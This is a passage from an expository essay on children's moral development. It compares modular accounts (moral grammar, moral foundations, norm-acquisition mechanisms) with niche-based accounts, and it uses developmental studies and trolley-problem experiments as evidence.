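# How Moral Competence Develops: Modular and Niche-Based Accounts

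## What moral competence is and what needs explaining

Moral competence is the capacity to notice what matters morally in a situation, judge it, be moved by the judgement and give reasons for it. Nearly everyone acquires some of it in childhood, but researchers disagree about how. Modular accounts explain it mainly by inherited mental mechanisms, each specialised for one kind of problem, and niche accounts mainly by the social surroundings that adults, peers and communities arrange for the young. Few people hold either view in a pure form. As Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) point out in *Moral Development*, even today's moral nativists, who hold that children inherit important parts of morality rather than learning them, accept that cultural learning elaborates what is inherited, while researchers on socialisation no longer try to rebut nativism. An invented nursery scene helps show what remains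 in dispute.

### A snatched toy

Mia is three. She sees Leo pull a toy truck out of Sam's hands and shouts, "No! That's Sam's. He's crying."

To see the truck changing hands as a taking, Mia needs some idea of whose truck it is, and children acquire that idea piecemeal. In *Who Is the Rightful Owner*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked 96 Chinese children aged three to five about objects that someone had given away, stolen, lost or abandoned. Three-year-olds understood that stealing does not make the thief the owner. Children did not judge correctly who owned a gift until four, or who owned a lost or abandoned object until five. So Mia might object just as loudly if Sam had given Leo the truck.

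She also judges that Leo did wrong, which is more than disliking what he did. Psychologists test for the difference by asking children whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if a grown-up allowed it. Three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would still be wrong. Smetana and Ball (2017) report that by age three, children judge moral violations wrong because they are harmful or unfair, not simply because someone prohibits them. Children make these judgements about physical harm earlier than about psychological harm, which is harder to see.

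Mia shouts even though she has lost nothing herself. In *Restorative Justice in Children*, Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2015) studied this kind of intervention with German children. Each child sat at a turntable with a "victim" puppet and a "thief" puppet, and could pull a rope to move toys or cookies away from the thief and into a "cave" where nobody could reach them. Three-year-olds pulled the rope as often when the puppet had lost its things as when they had lost their own. When a second version of the table let them turn it either way, they mostly returned the goods to the owner. In both versions, they responded no more to theft than to a loss from which nobody gained. Riedl and colleagues conclude that the children were attending more to the victim's plight than to the thief's misdeed. If so, a child can be moved to help without having judged that anyone did wrong.

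Last, Mia gives a reason that can persuade Leo only if he shares the value behind it. In *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* (2018), pairs of three-year-olds and of five-year-olds had to identify and punish a rule-breaker. When the rule applied only to that situation (yellow toys go in the yellow box), children of both ages mostly justified the punishment by citing the rule. Mia states two facts about Sam without citing a rule, and leaves Leo to work out the rest.

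Researchers usually observe protest, which does not separate these four parts. Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children's understanding of violations of property rights*, had an actor take an object and try to throw it away. Two- and three-year-olds both protested when the object was their own, but only the three-year-olds protested more over a third party's object than over one belonging to the actor. Protest alone does not show whether the two-year-olds failed to notice, failed to judge, or did not care enough to speak up. Positive results are also ambiguous. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) argue that when children in experiments object to broken game rules, their reaction has more than one possible explanation. A child might, for instance, be objecting to disobedience towards an authority.

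Whether children protest also depends on the social setting. *Three-year-old children intervene in third-party moral transgressions* (Vaish, Missana and Tomasello, 2011) reports that children protested when one puppet destroyed a picture or clay sculpture that another puppet had made before leaving the room. The experimenters had the victim leave because children in earlier work had protested little when an adult victim was present, perhaps because they expected her to stand up for herself. The paper also mentions a naturalistic study by Ingram and Bering, in which three- and four-year-olds often told an adult about wrongs done to themselves but rarely about wrongs done to others. A child can therefore act as Mia does, but this isn't how children typically behave.

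Other writers define the subject differently. In *Moral competence and the democratic way of living*, Lind defines moral competence as judging and acting by one's own principles and settling conflicts by discussion without fear. This is much more than anyone expects of Mia. Kaufman and Killen (2024) define "moral cognition" as interpreting, reasoning and judging about welfare, rights and fairness, which covers much of the list above but leaves out being moved.

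Both modular and niche accounts arose against the stage theories of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg. Piaget, who interviewed children and watched them play games, concluded in 1932 that young children treat rules as fixed commands from adults and only later come to see them as agreements. Kohlberg put moral dilemmas to older children and adults, scored the reasons they gave, and arranged those reasons in six stages, from avoiding punishment up to universal principles. Both men thought that young children confuse morality with convention. On that view Mia is only repeating what grown-ups have told her. The findings above make this hard to believe, and Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) add that preschoolers, long regarded as followers of norms only, also enforce them on others and try to teach offenders the right way to do things. (A norm here is a rule of conduct that members of a group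 follow, expect others to follow and enforce.)

### What any account must explain

Moral competence appears early. By age three, children protest when one puppet destroys another's property, try to divide things fairly, and show guilt when they misbehave. According to Vaish and Tomasello, helping develops mainly between ages one and three, and norm enforcement mainly between three and five. They caution that nobody yet knows whether children under three understand norms as agreements.

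Children also acquire moral competence reliably. Infants everywhere hit and bite, and most of them become children who condemn unprovoked violence, even though they have different parents and some get hardly any explicit teaching about right and wrong.

Children judge cases that nobody has taught them, as Mia does with Leo, Sam and the truck. She could probably also adjust her judgement if she learned new details, which memorised verdicts alone would not allow. *Three-year-olds have a sophisticated understanding of morality* (Reynolds, 2023) describes research in which three-year-olds judged a transgression less harshly once they heard a good, prosocial excuse for it.

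Communities still differ in their moral views. According to Dahl and Srinivasan, children around the world mostly agree about unprovoked violence but disagree about force used to defend one's honour or on an authority's orders. People also disagree, both within and between communities, about which creatures have moral standing, whom to obey and which groups deserve loyalty.

People also reason aloud about morality, and their conclusions change as they grow. Older children are more willing to accept exceptions, such as an unequal division or a refusal to help someone in need. Adolescents who learn about the structural causes of inequality tend to become more favourable to redistribution. Researchers disagree about whether such reasoning produces moral judgements or mostly follows quick emotional intuitions.

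These facts do not all favour one side. We would expect early and reliable acquisition if moral competence comes from an inherited mechanism, and differences between communities if it depends on children's surroundings. Judging new cases requires some way of generalising, which both sides say they can provide. Explicit reasoning is hard to reconcile with the view that moral judgement is fast and automatic, or with the view that children absorb whatever adults teach them. Dahl and Srinivasan add that the young sometimes reject the morality of their elders, as happened with slavery, a fact that most nativists and socialisation theorists have not addressed.

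### What a module is

The idea that the mind has separate faculties for separate subjects is old. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Modularity* traces one version to Franz Joseph Gall, who assigned music one faculty and mathematics another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea its modern form in 1983, with nine features that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists in his original order:

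1. domain specificity: the system deals with one kind of subject matter
2. mandatory operation: it runs whether or not the person wants it to
3. limited central accessibility: the person has little conscious access to its workings
4. fast processing
5. informational encapsulation: it cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows
6. "shallow" outputs: it delivers something simple, which other systems then interpret
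7. fixed neural architecture
8. characteristic and specific breakdown patterns
9. characteristic pace and sequence of development

Visual illusions illustrate encapsulation. Someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer, because that knowledge does not reach the visual system.

Few people claim that moral judgement has all nine features on Fodor's list, and evolutionary psychologists complain that critics keep holding them to it. According to Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, evolutionary psychologists use "module" to mean a functionally specialised mechanism, one that does a particular job whether or not it is fast, automatic or encapsulated. Peter Carruthers goes further in *The Mind is a System of Selected Modules*, noting that Fodor designed his account for input systems such as vision and proposing to begin from the loosest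 everyday sense of the word, an "isolable functional sub-component".

How much a modular account claims depends on how it defines a module. Finding a moral module that met Fodor's list of criteria would be remarkable. Under Carruthers's starting definition, it would be surprising if moral competence did *not* involve modules, since almost any complicated system has parts with particular functions. A useful middle definition is a mental mechanism that is specialised for one kind of problem and works largely independently of the rest of the mind. A modular account using this definition could turn out to be false, and it does not require moral judgements to persist even when we know better, as optical illusions do.

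"Modular", "innate" and "early" are also different claims, though arguments about morality often confuse them. Skilled reading is fast, specialised and mandatory, in that readers cannot look at a familiar word without reading it. Yet reading takes years to learn, and writing is far too recent for natural selection to have built a mechanism for it, so a specialised mechanism need not be innate. An innate trait need not be specialised either. The ability to associate one event with another is presumably inherited, and it serves for food, faces and danger alike. Nor does the age at which a trait appears show whether it is innate, since puberty is inherited but comes late, and children learn their own names early.

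This last possibility deserves the most care because so much of the evidence for moral nativism is evidence that moral abilities appear early. By age three, children have already had plenty of experience that bears on morality. Infants both help and hit others by their first birthday, and their families respond with strong encouragement and disapproval.

### Niches, scaffolds and networks

Niche accounts borrow their central term from biology, where niche construction is the process by which organisms change their surroundings and so change the conditions they and their descendants face. Beavers dam streams, and their young grow up beside the ponds that form. People build nurseries, where children share a limited number of toys and adults handle the disputes that follow.

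The resulting surroundings are the child's developmental niche, the organised physical and social environment in which she grows up and learns. Charles Super and Sara Harkness, who introduced the term into the study of child development, divided the niche into physical and social settings, customs of child-rearing, and the psychology of caretakers, including their beliefs about what children are like. For Mia these might be a room with shared toys, a routine of taking turns, and a teacher who believes that three-year-olds can understand why snatching is wrong. Super and Harkness also stressed that the child influences her niche in turn, since her age and temperament change how adults treat her.

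Scaffolding is support from others that lets a learner do and learn what she could not manage alone. For example, the teacher might point at Sam's face and ask Leo how Sam is feeling. Leo would not have thought to look, but once asked, he can take the next step himself. Later, if all goes well, he will not need to be asked.

A social network is the pattern of ties between people through which conduct, approval and information pass. It also includes people who don't mean to teach. If Leo's friends laugh when he grabs the truck, he learns from that too.

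A convinced nativist can use all of these terms, and agree that children have teachers and friends, without accepting a niche account. Niche theorists differ in claiming that such surroundings explain much of what modular accounts attribute to inherited mechanisms.

### Two questions in place of one

"Nature or nurture?" is a poor way to put the disagreement because it combines two questions. The first is how specialised the mechanism behind moral competence is. Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, divides this into whether domain-specific dispositions rest on autonomous mechanisms or are applications of more general abilities, and how large the domains are. Mechanisms for detecting theft, for norms of every sort and for learning anything at all are very different proposals.

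The other question is where the mechanism's information comes from. Some mechanism in Mia registers taking what another child holds as an offence. She may have inherited that information through genes shaped by natural selection, worked it out from what happened when she grabbed things, or picked it up from people around her. Most theorists allow some mixture of these.

Evidence on the second question is easy to overinterpret. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* reports a link between parents' sensitivity to justice and their preschool children's early brain responses to moral violations, which in turn predicted whether the child would step in. The authors write that the parents' values influence the children. They may be right, but parents also pass on genes, and the correlation could arise either way.

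The main positions on moral competence include moral grammar, niche theory and constructivism. Moral grammar is a proposed innate system of unconscious rules, modeled on Noam Chomsky's account of language. The leading niche theorists are the philosopher Kim Sterelny and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. Constructivists hold that children build their moral views by making sense of their dealings with others.

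| Position | How specialised is the mechanism? | Where does its information come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral grammar | Highly: it serves moral judgement | Mostly inheritance |
| Innate norm-acquisition mechanism | Specialised for norms, moral or otherwise | Inheritance for the machinery, the community for the norms |
| Constructivism | Moderately: general reasoning that comes to treat moral matters as distinct | The child's own interactions with others |
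| Sterelny | Less: several capacities with wider uses | Surroundings that earlier generations organised |
| Heyes | Little at the outset: largely domain-general learning | Other people, whether or not they mean to teach |
| Behaviourism | Not at all | Rewards and punishments |

These placements are rough, and some of the people concerned would adjust them. The norm-acquisition mechanism is hard to describe in the old terms because it is innate and specialised, yet nearly everything a child believes about right and wrong would come from her community. Modular theorists can cite the mechanism itself in support of their view, while niche theorists can cite most of what the child learns through it.

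The two questions also call for different evidence. If moral judgement has its own mechanism, it should sometimes fail while other thinking stays intact, or the reverse. If its information comes from the surroundings, children raised in different surroundings should develop different judgements, and children with too little of the right experience should develop less moral competence. Moral grammar is the most open to refutation of these positions because it makes strong claims on both questions.

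## The modular account: moral grammar, innate foundations and norm acquisition

Modular theorists agree that children inherit mental equipment for morality, but disagree about how much it contains. Moral grammar theorists make the strongest claim, that children inherit the moral rules themselves, or at least their general plan. Moral foundations theorists think children inherit only a handful of sensitivities, such as to suffering, cheating or disloyalty, which each culture develops into its own rules. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich think children inherit an ability to learn rules, and learn nearly all of them from their group.

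### Moral grammar

English speakers can hear that "the truck red is Sam's" is wrong, though few could state the rule it breaks. Chomsky attributed such judgements to an unconscious grammar. *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) describes this grammar as the operations that let any normally developing human produce and understand a limitless range of sentences. Chomsky argued that children could not acquire a grammar from what they hear unless an inherited language faculty guided them.

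In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls compared the sense of justice to this sense of grammar. The legal scholar John Mikhail, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and the psychologist Marc Hauser later turned the comparison into a research programme. People judge actions they have never come across, much as they understand new sentences, and they often cannot say how they do it. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, therefore separate a person's operative principles, which produce her judgements, from her express principles, which she offers when asked to justify them. If Mikhail and colleagues are right, the reasons people give, which Kohlberg scored, are poor evidence of how they reach their judgements.

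Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) describes the programme's assumptions as "mentalist, modular and nativist". By "mentalist" he means that moral judgement depends on how the mind represents an action. He thinks the evidence gives the hypothesis "at least modest support".

Moral grammarians accept that cultures differ. Chomsky and his followers explained many differences between languages by parameters, inherited settings that a child fixes according to the language around her. Hauser applied the same idea to morality in his 2006 book *Moral Minds*. He argued that every child has the same principles, while her community settles matters such as which killings are permitted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* therefore classes moral grammar as a hybrid of innate and cultural factors, even though it is the most nativist theory in the debate.

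### From a scene to a verdict

A moral grammar needs a way to describe actions, because one movement can amount to several acts. Leo takes the truck by pulling it, and he makes Sam cry by taking it. Mikhail and colleagues borrowed this "by" relation from the philosopher Alvin Goldman and used it to draw "act trees", diagrams in which each act branches into the further acts it brings about. They propose that people unconsciously build something like an act tree and base their moral judgments on it. Two descriptions of the same event can therefore produce different verdicts if they lead people to build different trees.

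The standard examples are trolley problems, which Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced into philosophy. In the version known as Switch or Bystander, Denise is a passenger on a train whose brakes have failed and whose driver has fainted. Five people on the track ahead cannot get off it in time. Denise can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, gives a timed act tree for this case, which one can read as a series of steps:

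1. Put the events in order. Denise throws the switch and the train turns, at which point the five are out of danger. Only later does the train hit the man on the side track, and he dies after that.
2. Work out what causes what. Turning the train causes both the rescue and the collision. The collision contributes nothing to the rescue, which has already happened.
3. Label the events in legal terms. When the train hits the man, that is a battery (roughly, harmful contact with someone who has not consented to it). His death is a homicide.
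4. Sort the events by intention. Start from the good result that Denise presumably wants and trace its causes back to her hand on the switch. Anything on that chain is a means, and anything that branches off it is a side effect. The battery and the homicide both branch off.
5. Apply the rules.

Mikhail thinks two rules are enough to explain a very large class of such cases. The first prohibits intentional battery. The second, the principle of double effect from moral philosophy, allows a person to cause harm in pursuit of a good end if the harm is a foreseen side effect rather than the means to that end. It usually also requires that the good outweigh the harm and that no better option be available. Denise may throw the switch because the battery she foresees is not her means of saving the five, five lives outweigh one, and she has no third option.

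In Footbridge, Frank stands above the track beside a large man with a heavy backpack, and he can stop the train only by shoving the man in front of it. Mikhail's tree for this case contains three acts of battery: Frank touches the man, throws him, and causes the train to hit him. All three come before the rescue and lead to it, so they are means. The ban on intentional battery therefore applies, and the principle of double effect does not allow an exception, however many people Frank would save.

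The man's *death*, however, is still a side effect in Mikhail's tree. Frank needs the man's body to stop the train, but his plan would work just as well if the man survived. The rule therefore has to concern battery, because a ban on intended killing would not apply to what Frank does.

The analysis is more specific than most theories in moral psychology, and Mikhail's 2011 book adds formal definitions, including one of homicide and two that distinguish what an agent knowingly brings about from what she intends. The book also includes a Principle of Natural Liberty, which permits any act that no rule forbids. Mikhail points out that lawyers sort actions into ends, means and side effects in many areas, including the laws of war, physician-assisted suicide and negligence. He thinks ordinary people are intuitive lawyers who do the same sorting without training.

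In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested whether people judge as the analysis predicts by putting several trolley cases to some 5,000 visitors to a website, from 120 countries. Of those asked, 89% thought it permissible for Denise to turn the train, and 11% thought it permissible for Frank to push the man. These figures use only the first case each person saw, so answers to one case could not affect answers to the other. The same pattern appeared in all 36 demographic groups large enough to test, including groups defined by religion, age, education and nationality.

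The agreement is impressive, but the sample was less varied than "120 countries" suggests. Everyone read English and had found a Harvard website, and 2,218 of the 2,646 people who judged this pair of cases were American. The study shows that educated, English-speaking internet users in 2003 largely agreed with each other, but it does not show that humans in general do.

### Loop

Switch and Footbridge differ in too many ways to show that double effect explains why people judge them differently. Unlike Denise, Frank uses a man as a means, but he also creates a new threat, where she redirects an existing one, and he puts his hands on his victim. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that up-close, personal harm of this kind sets off an emotional reaction that harm at a distance does not. If so, people would recoil from what Frank does without any unconscious legal analysis.

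Thomson's Loop case removes some of these differences. The side track curves back to rejoin the main one, so turning the train saves the five only if it hits the man there and he slows it down. Nobody pushes anyone, but the man's body is still the means of rescue. Many people, Thomson included, feel that turning the train is permissible here if it is permissible in Switch, since it is hard to believe that a little extra track could matter so much. This judgment is hard to reconcile with explaining Switch by double effect.

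Hauser and colleagues tested a close variant of Loop, in which Ned can send the train temporarily onto a side track where a heavy man will slow it down. They paired it with a nearly identical case in which Oscar can send the train toward a heavy object that will slow it down, but a man is standing in front of the object. Only Ned's plan requires the train to hit the man, since the object would slow the train in Oscar's case even if the man jumped clear.

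| Case | Battery is | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Switch (Denise) | a side effect | 89% |
| Footbridge (Frank) | a means | 11% |
| Loop-like case (Ned) | a means | 56% |
| Heavy object (Oscar) | a side effect | 72% |

If people simply applied Mikhail's two rules, most would condemn Ned, but most don't. Hauser and colleagues, Mikhail among them, reply by comparing Ned with Oscar. Both men throw a switch without touching anyone, and the same number of people die in each case, yet 16 percentage points fewer people approve of Ned's action. Greene's contrast between personal and impersonal harm cannot explain this difference. Hauser and colleagues conclude that people, as a group, do use the principle of double effect.

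That reply has some support, since the difference is very unlikely to be chance and appeared in all sixteen subgroups large enough to test. But it is small next to the 45-point gap between Ned and Frank, who both use a battery as a means. Something other than the distinction between means and side effects must therefore account for most of what people feel about Footbridge. A moral grammarian could say that three batteries are worse than one, or that committing battery with one's own hands is worse than committing it by train. Either might be true, but each adds a rule to a theory that was appealing because it needed only two.

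Denise and Oscar both cause harm only as a side effect, yet their ratings in the table differ by 17 points, slightly more than the gap between Ned and Oscar. This difference may not mean much, because the two stories vary in their details and nobody designed them as a pair. But it does suggest that features outside the two rules can shift people's judgements as much as the distinction between means and side effects does.

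Mikhail could also appeal to Chomsky's distinction between competence, what people tacitly know, and performance, how they use that knowledge on a given occasion. Tired or distracted speakers say ungrammatical things even though they still know the grammar. Perhaps some people who judged that Ned may throw the switch made a similar performance error because they were distracted by the number of lives he would save. This explanation is less plausible for philosophers who still approve of turning the train in Loop after years of thinking about it.

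### What people can say about their judgements

Mikhail often quotes his participants' written explanations of their answers. A typical one is "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable." In their 1998 poster, Mikhail and colleagues reported three experiments with 125 adults, who largely agreed in their judgements but gave widely varying explanations.

Hauser and colleagues measured this more carefully. They examined how 597 people justified approving of Denise but condemning Frank. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or added assumptions, such as that a man's body could not stop a train. They counted an answer as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the cases and claimed that the difference mattered. Even by this generous standard, only 30% of the remaining answers were sufficient. The figure was 41% among people who had read some moral philosophy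 and 27% among the others.

The numbers are much smaller for Ned and Oscar. Only 5.8% of those who judged both cases in one sitting judged them differently, presumably because the stories look so alike side by side. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had seen one case and given the answer that double effect predicts, and showed them the other about 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, a third approved of Oscar and condemned Ned. The researchers discarded unusable explanations, and three of the remaining 23 were sufficient.

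So people sometimes follow a principle that they cannot state, which counts against the idea that moral judgement always starts from conscious rules. This does not show that the principle is innate. Mikhail and colleagues argued in 1998 that people cannot explicitly teach principles they cannot consciously access, so these principles must develop from an innate faculty. But children learn many things without explicit teaching, such as how close to stand to a stranger or when a joke has gone on too long. To rule out this kind of learning, moral grammarians need the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument that children's experience is too limited to supply the rules.

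The principle need not belong to a moral module either. Cushman and Young (2011) propose that many patterns in moral judgement derive from nonmoral psychology, especially from how people attribute causes and intentions. On their account, the contrast between means and side effects matters because people see harm done as a means as more intentional. Both had worked on the web study with Hauser and Mikhail, so the two sides accept much the same data. If Cushman and Young are right, steps 1, 2 and 4 of the Switch analysis rely on abilities that people also need to understand nonmoral actions, such as moving a chair. A specifically moral mechanism would then be needed only to label acts as battery or homicide and to supply the rules that apply to them.

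Mikhail fairly replies that Greene and others who explain trolley judgements by emotion must also explain how people recognise an action as one that deserves an emotional reaction. Someone reading about Frank sees only words on a screen, and must work out who does what to whom before feeling anything. A theory of moral judgement needs to explain how people do this, whether or not the mechanism is innate or specific to morality. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has a different worry, that a moral grammar leaves little role for explicit moral judgement.

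### Cheaters

Moral foundations theory comes out of evolutionary psychology, which starts from the problems our ancestors faced. Garvey (2018), in *The evolution of morality and its rollback*, gives the example of a mammoth hunt. Everyone benefits if the hunters cooperate, but each hunter would be safer hiding and joining the meal afterwards. Groups also need to share food between lucky and unlucky days, and their members do better if they share only with people who will share back. Calculating all this consciously would be slow, so a mechanism that spots a cheat at once and is usually right might do better than a more accurate one that responds too late.

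Leda Cosmides and John Tooby claimed to have found such a mechanism in modern people, using a reasoning puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. The original version shows four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and gives a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The visible faces are A, K, 4 and 7. To check the rule, you must turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4.

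Now each card stands for a child, and the rule is "if you take a biscuit, you must have tidied up". The visible faces read "took a biscuit", "took no biscuit", "tidied up" and "did not tidy up". The children to check are fairly obviously the one who took a biscuit and the one who didn't tidy up, although the logic is the same as before. People in Cosmides and Tooby's studies made the usual mistakes with abstract rules but fewer with social ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cosmides and Tooby concluded that moral judgement evolved as a separate capacity and is not just general reasoning applied to moral matters.

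The result is interesting, but this is a big conclusion to draw from it. The two puzzles differ in task as well as subject matter, because in one people test whether a rule is true, and in the other they assume the rule and look for who might have broken it. The second task may be easier whatever the rule is about. Adults have also had decades of practice at catching people who break social rules and almost none at checking claims about vowels, so their skill could be specialised without being inherited. Besides, finding cheats is only part of moral competence, since a shop detective can be excellent at it without disapproving of anyone.

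### Innate foundations

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph extended this style of explanation to morality as a whole. According to moral foundations theory, which they proposed in 2004 and later developed with Jesse Graham and others, natural selection has left people with several separate moral sensitivities. The usual list has five: care for the vulnerable, fairness in exchange, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity, which they link to avoiding disease. A cheater detector would fit under fairness.

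Haidt and Joseph use a weak notion of innateness. They borrow the psychologist Gary Marcus's image of the mind at birth as a first draft, which experience then revises. "Innate" here means organised in advance of experience, which does not imply unchangeable. The first draft of the care foundation might be little more than a readiness to be upset by a child in distress. Mia would then learn from the people around her that Sam's tears matter, that a fish's pain perhaps doesn't, and that some tears are faked. Children elsewhere would learn different lessons. Experience can also remove parts of the draft, so a whole foundation might play almost no part in the morality of some communities.

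The theory takes its idea of modules from Dan Sperber, who distinguished the things a module evolved to respond to from all the things that actually set it off. A mechanism for noticing one's own children's distress may also respond to seal pups and cartoon deer. Sperber also suggested that an inherited learning module could generate many narrower modules as a child meets particular cases. Haidt and Joseph use this idea to explain how adults can have instant, automatic reactions to things no ancestor encountered, such as flag burning. They don't insist on modules, and someone who doubts them can still accept the weaker claim that people are prepared to learn some moral lessons more easily than others.

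Much of the supporting evidence concerns the speed and persistence of moral feeling. Haidt found that people who read about a disgusting but apparently harmless act often condemn it confidently and then cannot justify their judgement, which he calls moral dumbfounding. Stich (2008), in *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality*, describes an experiment by Thalia Wheatley and Haidt that used hypnosis to make people feel disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "often" or "take". They then judged behaviour more severely when its description contained their word. However, when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the experiments on incidental disgust in 2015, they found a small average effect, which might disappear once they allowed for unpublished studies that found no effect.

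Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek also found that American liberals base their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations more evenly. This finding is useful for understanding politics but is weak evidence about development, because adults could differ in this way whether they had revised innate foundations through experience or learned everything from their parents.

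The most damaging objection concerns the word "innate". Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued in 2011 that moral foundations theorists call moral knowledge innate without saying what genes and brain development supposedly put in place before a child starts learning. The phrase "organised in advance of experience" is true of nearly everything in a newborn's brain, including the parts that later let the child learn arbitrary things. Haidt and Joseph replied that psychologists can describe what a mind is prepared to learn without waiting for neuroscientists to explain how it is prepared.

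That seems right about genes and neurons, which Mikhail doesn't identify either. But he does describe the inherited rules, in enough detail for the 56% figure in the Ned case to count against his account. Moral foundations theorists have never said how much of fairness is innate. It could be a rule of equal shares, a dislike of getting less than others, or a tendency to pay attention when people divide things. The less is innate, the more of mature morality comes from experience, and a niche theorist could accept a small enough innate contribution without giving up anything important.

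Garvey notes a related difficulty. The recent ancestors of people in today's liberal democracies accepted slavery and the divine right of kings. If the same mechanisms underlie their attitudes and ours, those mechanisms cannot explain why attitudes changed.

### A mechanism for acquiring norms

Sripada and Stich's 2006 model avoids this difficulty by leaving the content of norms almost entirely to the group. It proposes an acquisition mechanism, which identifies the norms whose violation is usually punished in the surrounding culture, infers what they require, and passes them to an execution mechanism. The execution mechanism stores the norms in a "norm data base", detects when actual or possible behaviour would violate one, and produces motivation both to comply and to punish those who don't.

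Suppose Mia moves to a new nursery where children must leave their shoes at the door. On her first morning a teacher tells a boy off for walking onto the carpet in his boots, but nobody minds that other children are wearing hats. Mia has to notice which behaviour drew the scolding and infer a rule of the right breadth, one that covers all outdoor shoes and not just boots or just that boy. Once the rule is in the data base, she will want to take off her own shoes, and when Leo forgets she will want somebody to tell him off.

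That motivation is intrinsic, in Stich's terms. Mia would feel some pull to take off her shoes even in an empty room, so she isn't acting merely to avoid a scolding. Stich rejects the idea that people comply mainly to avoid feeling guilty. He says he hardly thinks about the prospect of guilt when he returns a lost wallet, and most of his students report the same in what he admits are informal surveys. He and Sripada think there is good evidence that emotions drive the urge to punish, but weaker evidence that they drive compliance. Their diagram includes a second route to moral judgement, through explicit reasoning, that may bypass both the norm mechanism and the emotions.

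Stich sees no reason to give cooperation a special place in an account of what counts as moral, since the mechanism for acquiring norms takes in whatever norms prevail, helpful or not. He disagrees here with the philosopher Richard Joyce, who had argued that moral judgement evolved mainly to make people cooperate. Most societies have norms about killing and assault, but also about what to eat, how to dispose of the dead, and how to show deference to people of high rank. Such norms are as widespread as norms of reciprocity.

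This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that three- and four-year-olds treat hitting as wrong whatever the rules are. Stich and Daniel Kelly argue that any norm in the data base will *feel* independent of authority, because imagining the rule abolished doesn't change a person's motivation to comply and to punish. But then Mia's shoe rule should feel as binding as the rule against hitting, and in the standard experiments children say that such rules depend on what the grown-ups decide. Stich responds by attacking the standard experiments. As he reads the literature, the distinction between morality and convention, at least as Elliot Turiel and his followers characterise it, is "a myth". He concedes that this is controversial. If he is wrong, the model needs a way to mark certain norms as special, which would bring back some of the innate content he wanted to do without.

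This is the modular theory closest to the niche account. Two children with identical mechanisms will acquire different norms in different nurseries, and the people who choose what gets punished largely determine what the children come to feel is right. The mechanism explains only why children look for norms and why they care about norms they have no selfish reason to follow.

Sripada and Stich's model still differs from the niche account in two ways. First, they assume that the readiness to look for norms is inherited, whereas a niche theorist can ask whether children learn this too, from adults who keep drawing their attention to rules. Second, adults in the model do little except punish, and the child infers the norm. They don't point at Sam's face and ask how he is feeling, or explain that the carpet is where the babies crawl. If explanations of this kind change what a child learns, and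 not just how fast, the model omits part of how norms pass between generations.

### Could the modules have gone?

All three theories rely on something that evolved long ago and still works. Garvey questions whether it still works. He grants, for the sake of argument, that cognitive modules for social life evolved in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. But organs that stop being useful can shrink or disappear, as the eyes of cave fish have. Garvey calls this evolutionary rollback, and thinks it may have happened to moral modules because legal institutions now serve much of the same function.

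He builds the case on the human habit of handing mental work over to our surroundings. We keep phone numbers in our phones, and orchestral players rely on a conductor to keep time. In experiments by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues, people who knew which computer folder held a piece of information remembered the folder better and the information worse. Courts, police and written contracts let us hand over moral work in the same way. A capuchin monkey that gets cucumber while its neighbour gets a grape has only its own anger to rely on, whereas a citizen whose car disappears can call the police. The law also affects people it fails to protect, because it stops them from taking revenge. Slaves, for example, had no legal remedy against their masters and could not punish them either.

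Evolutionary psychologists argue that evolution is too slow to have altered complex mechanisms since the Stone Age. Garvey replies that evolution builds such mechanisms slowly but can dismantle them quickly, because almost any random change to a complicated machine will break it. The loss may not even require genetic change, if children who grow up among laws and courts develop differently. He also denies that moral agreement between cultures shows a common inheritance, since different societies could each have decided that banning murder was a good idea.

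Garvey's conjecture is reasonable, but there is little evidence that rollback has actually happened. Sparrow's participants redirected their memories but did not lose the ability to remember. Garvey also cites the Stanford prison experiment as a sign that people's moral attitudes are not very robust, but later critics have shown that its organisers coached the guards. Courts do little for three-year-olds, and when Mia shouts at Leo, she is doing what Garvey says institutions have made unnecessary. The children who rescued a puppet's toys from a thief intervened themselves, although nurseries have their own authorities and telling a teacher looks like outsourcing on a small scale.

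The conjecture most directly challenges Cosmides and Tooby's view that our moral heuristics evolved for "a small world of relatives, friends, and neighbors" and have not changed since. Moral grammar is harder to challenge. Garvey suggests looking for attitudes that appear in every culture but are *not* obviously a good idea, because deliberate law-making could not easily explain them. The distinction between Ned and Oscar might be one, if it turns out to be universal. It is hard to imagine lawmakers adopting it for its usefulness, and most people who respond to it can't say what it is.

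Garvey's view threatens Sripada and Stich's account the least. He thinks that, in the extreme case, our Pleistocene inheritance might be only the idea that laws are to be obeyed and the knowledge that breaking them brings bad consequences, though he doubts it is that little. But a mind that starts out ready to learn the local rules and obey them already has most of a norm-acquisition mechanism.

### What each version predicts

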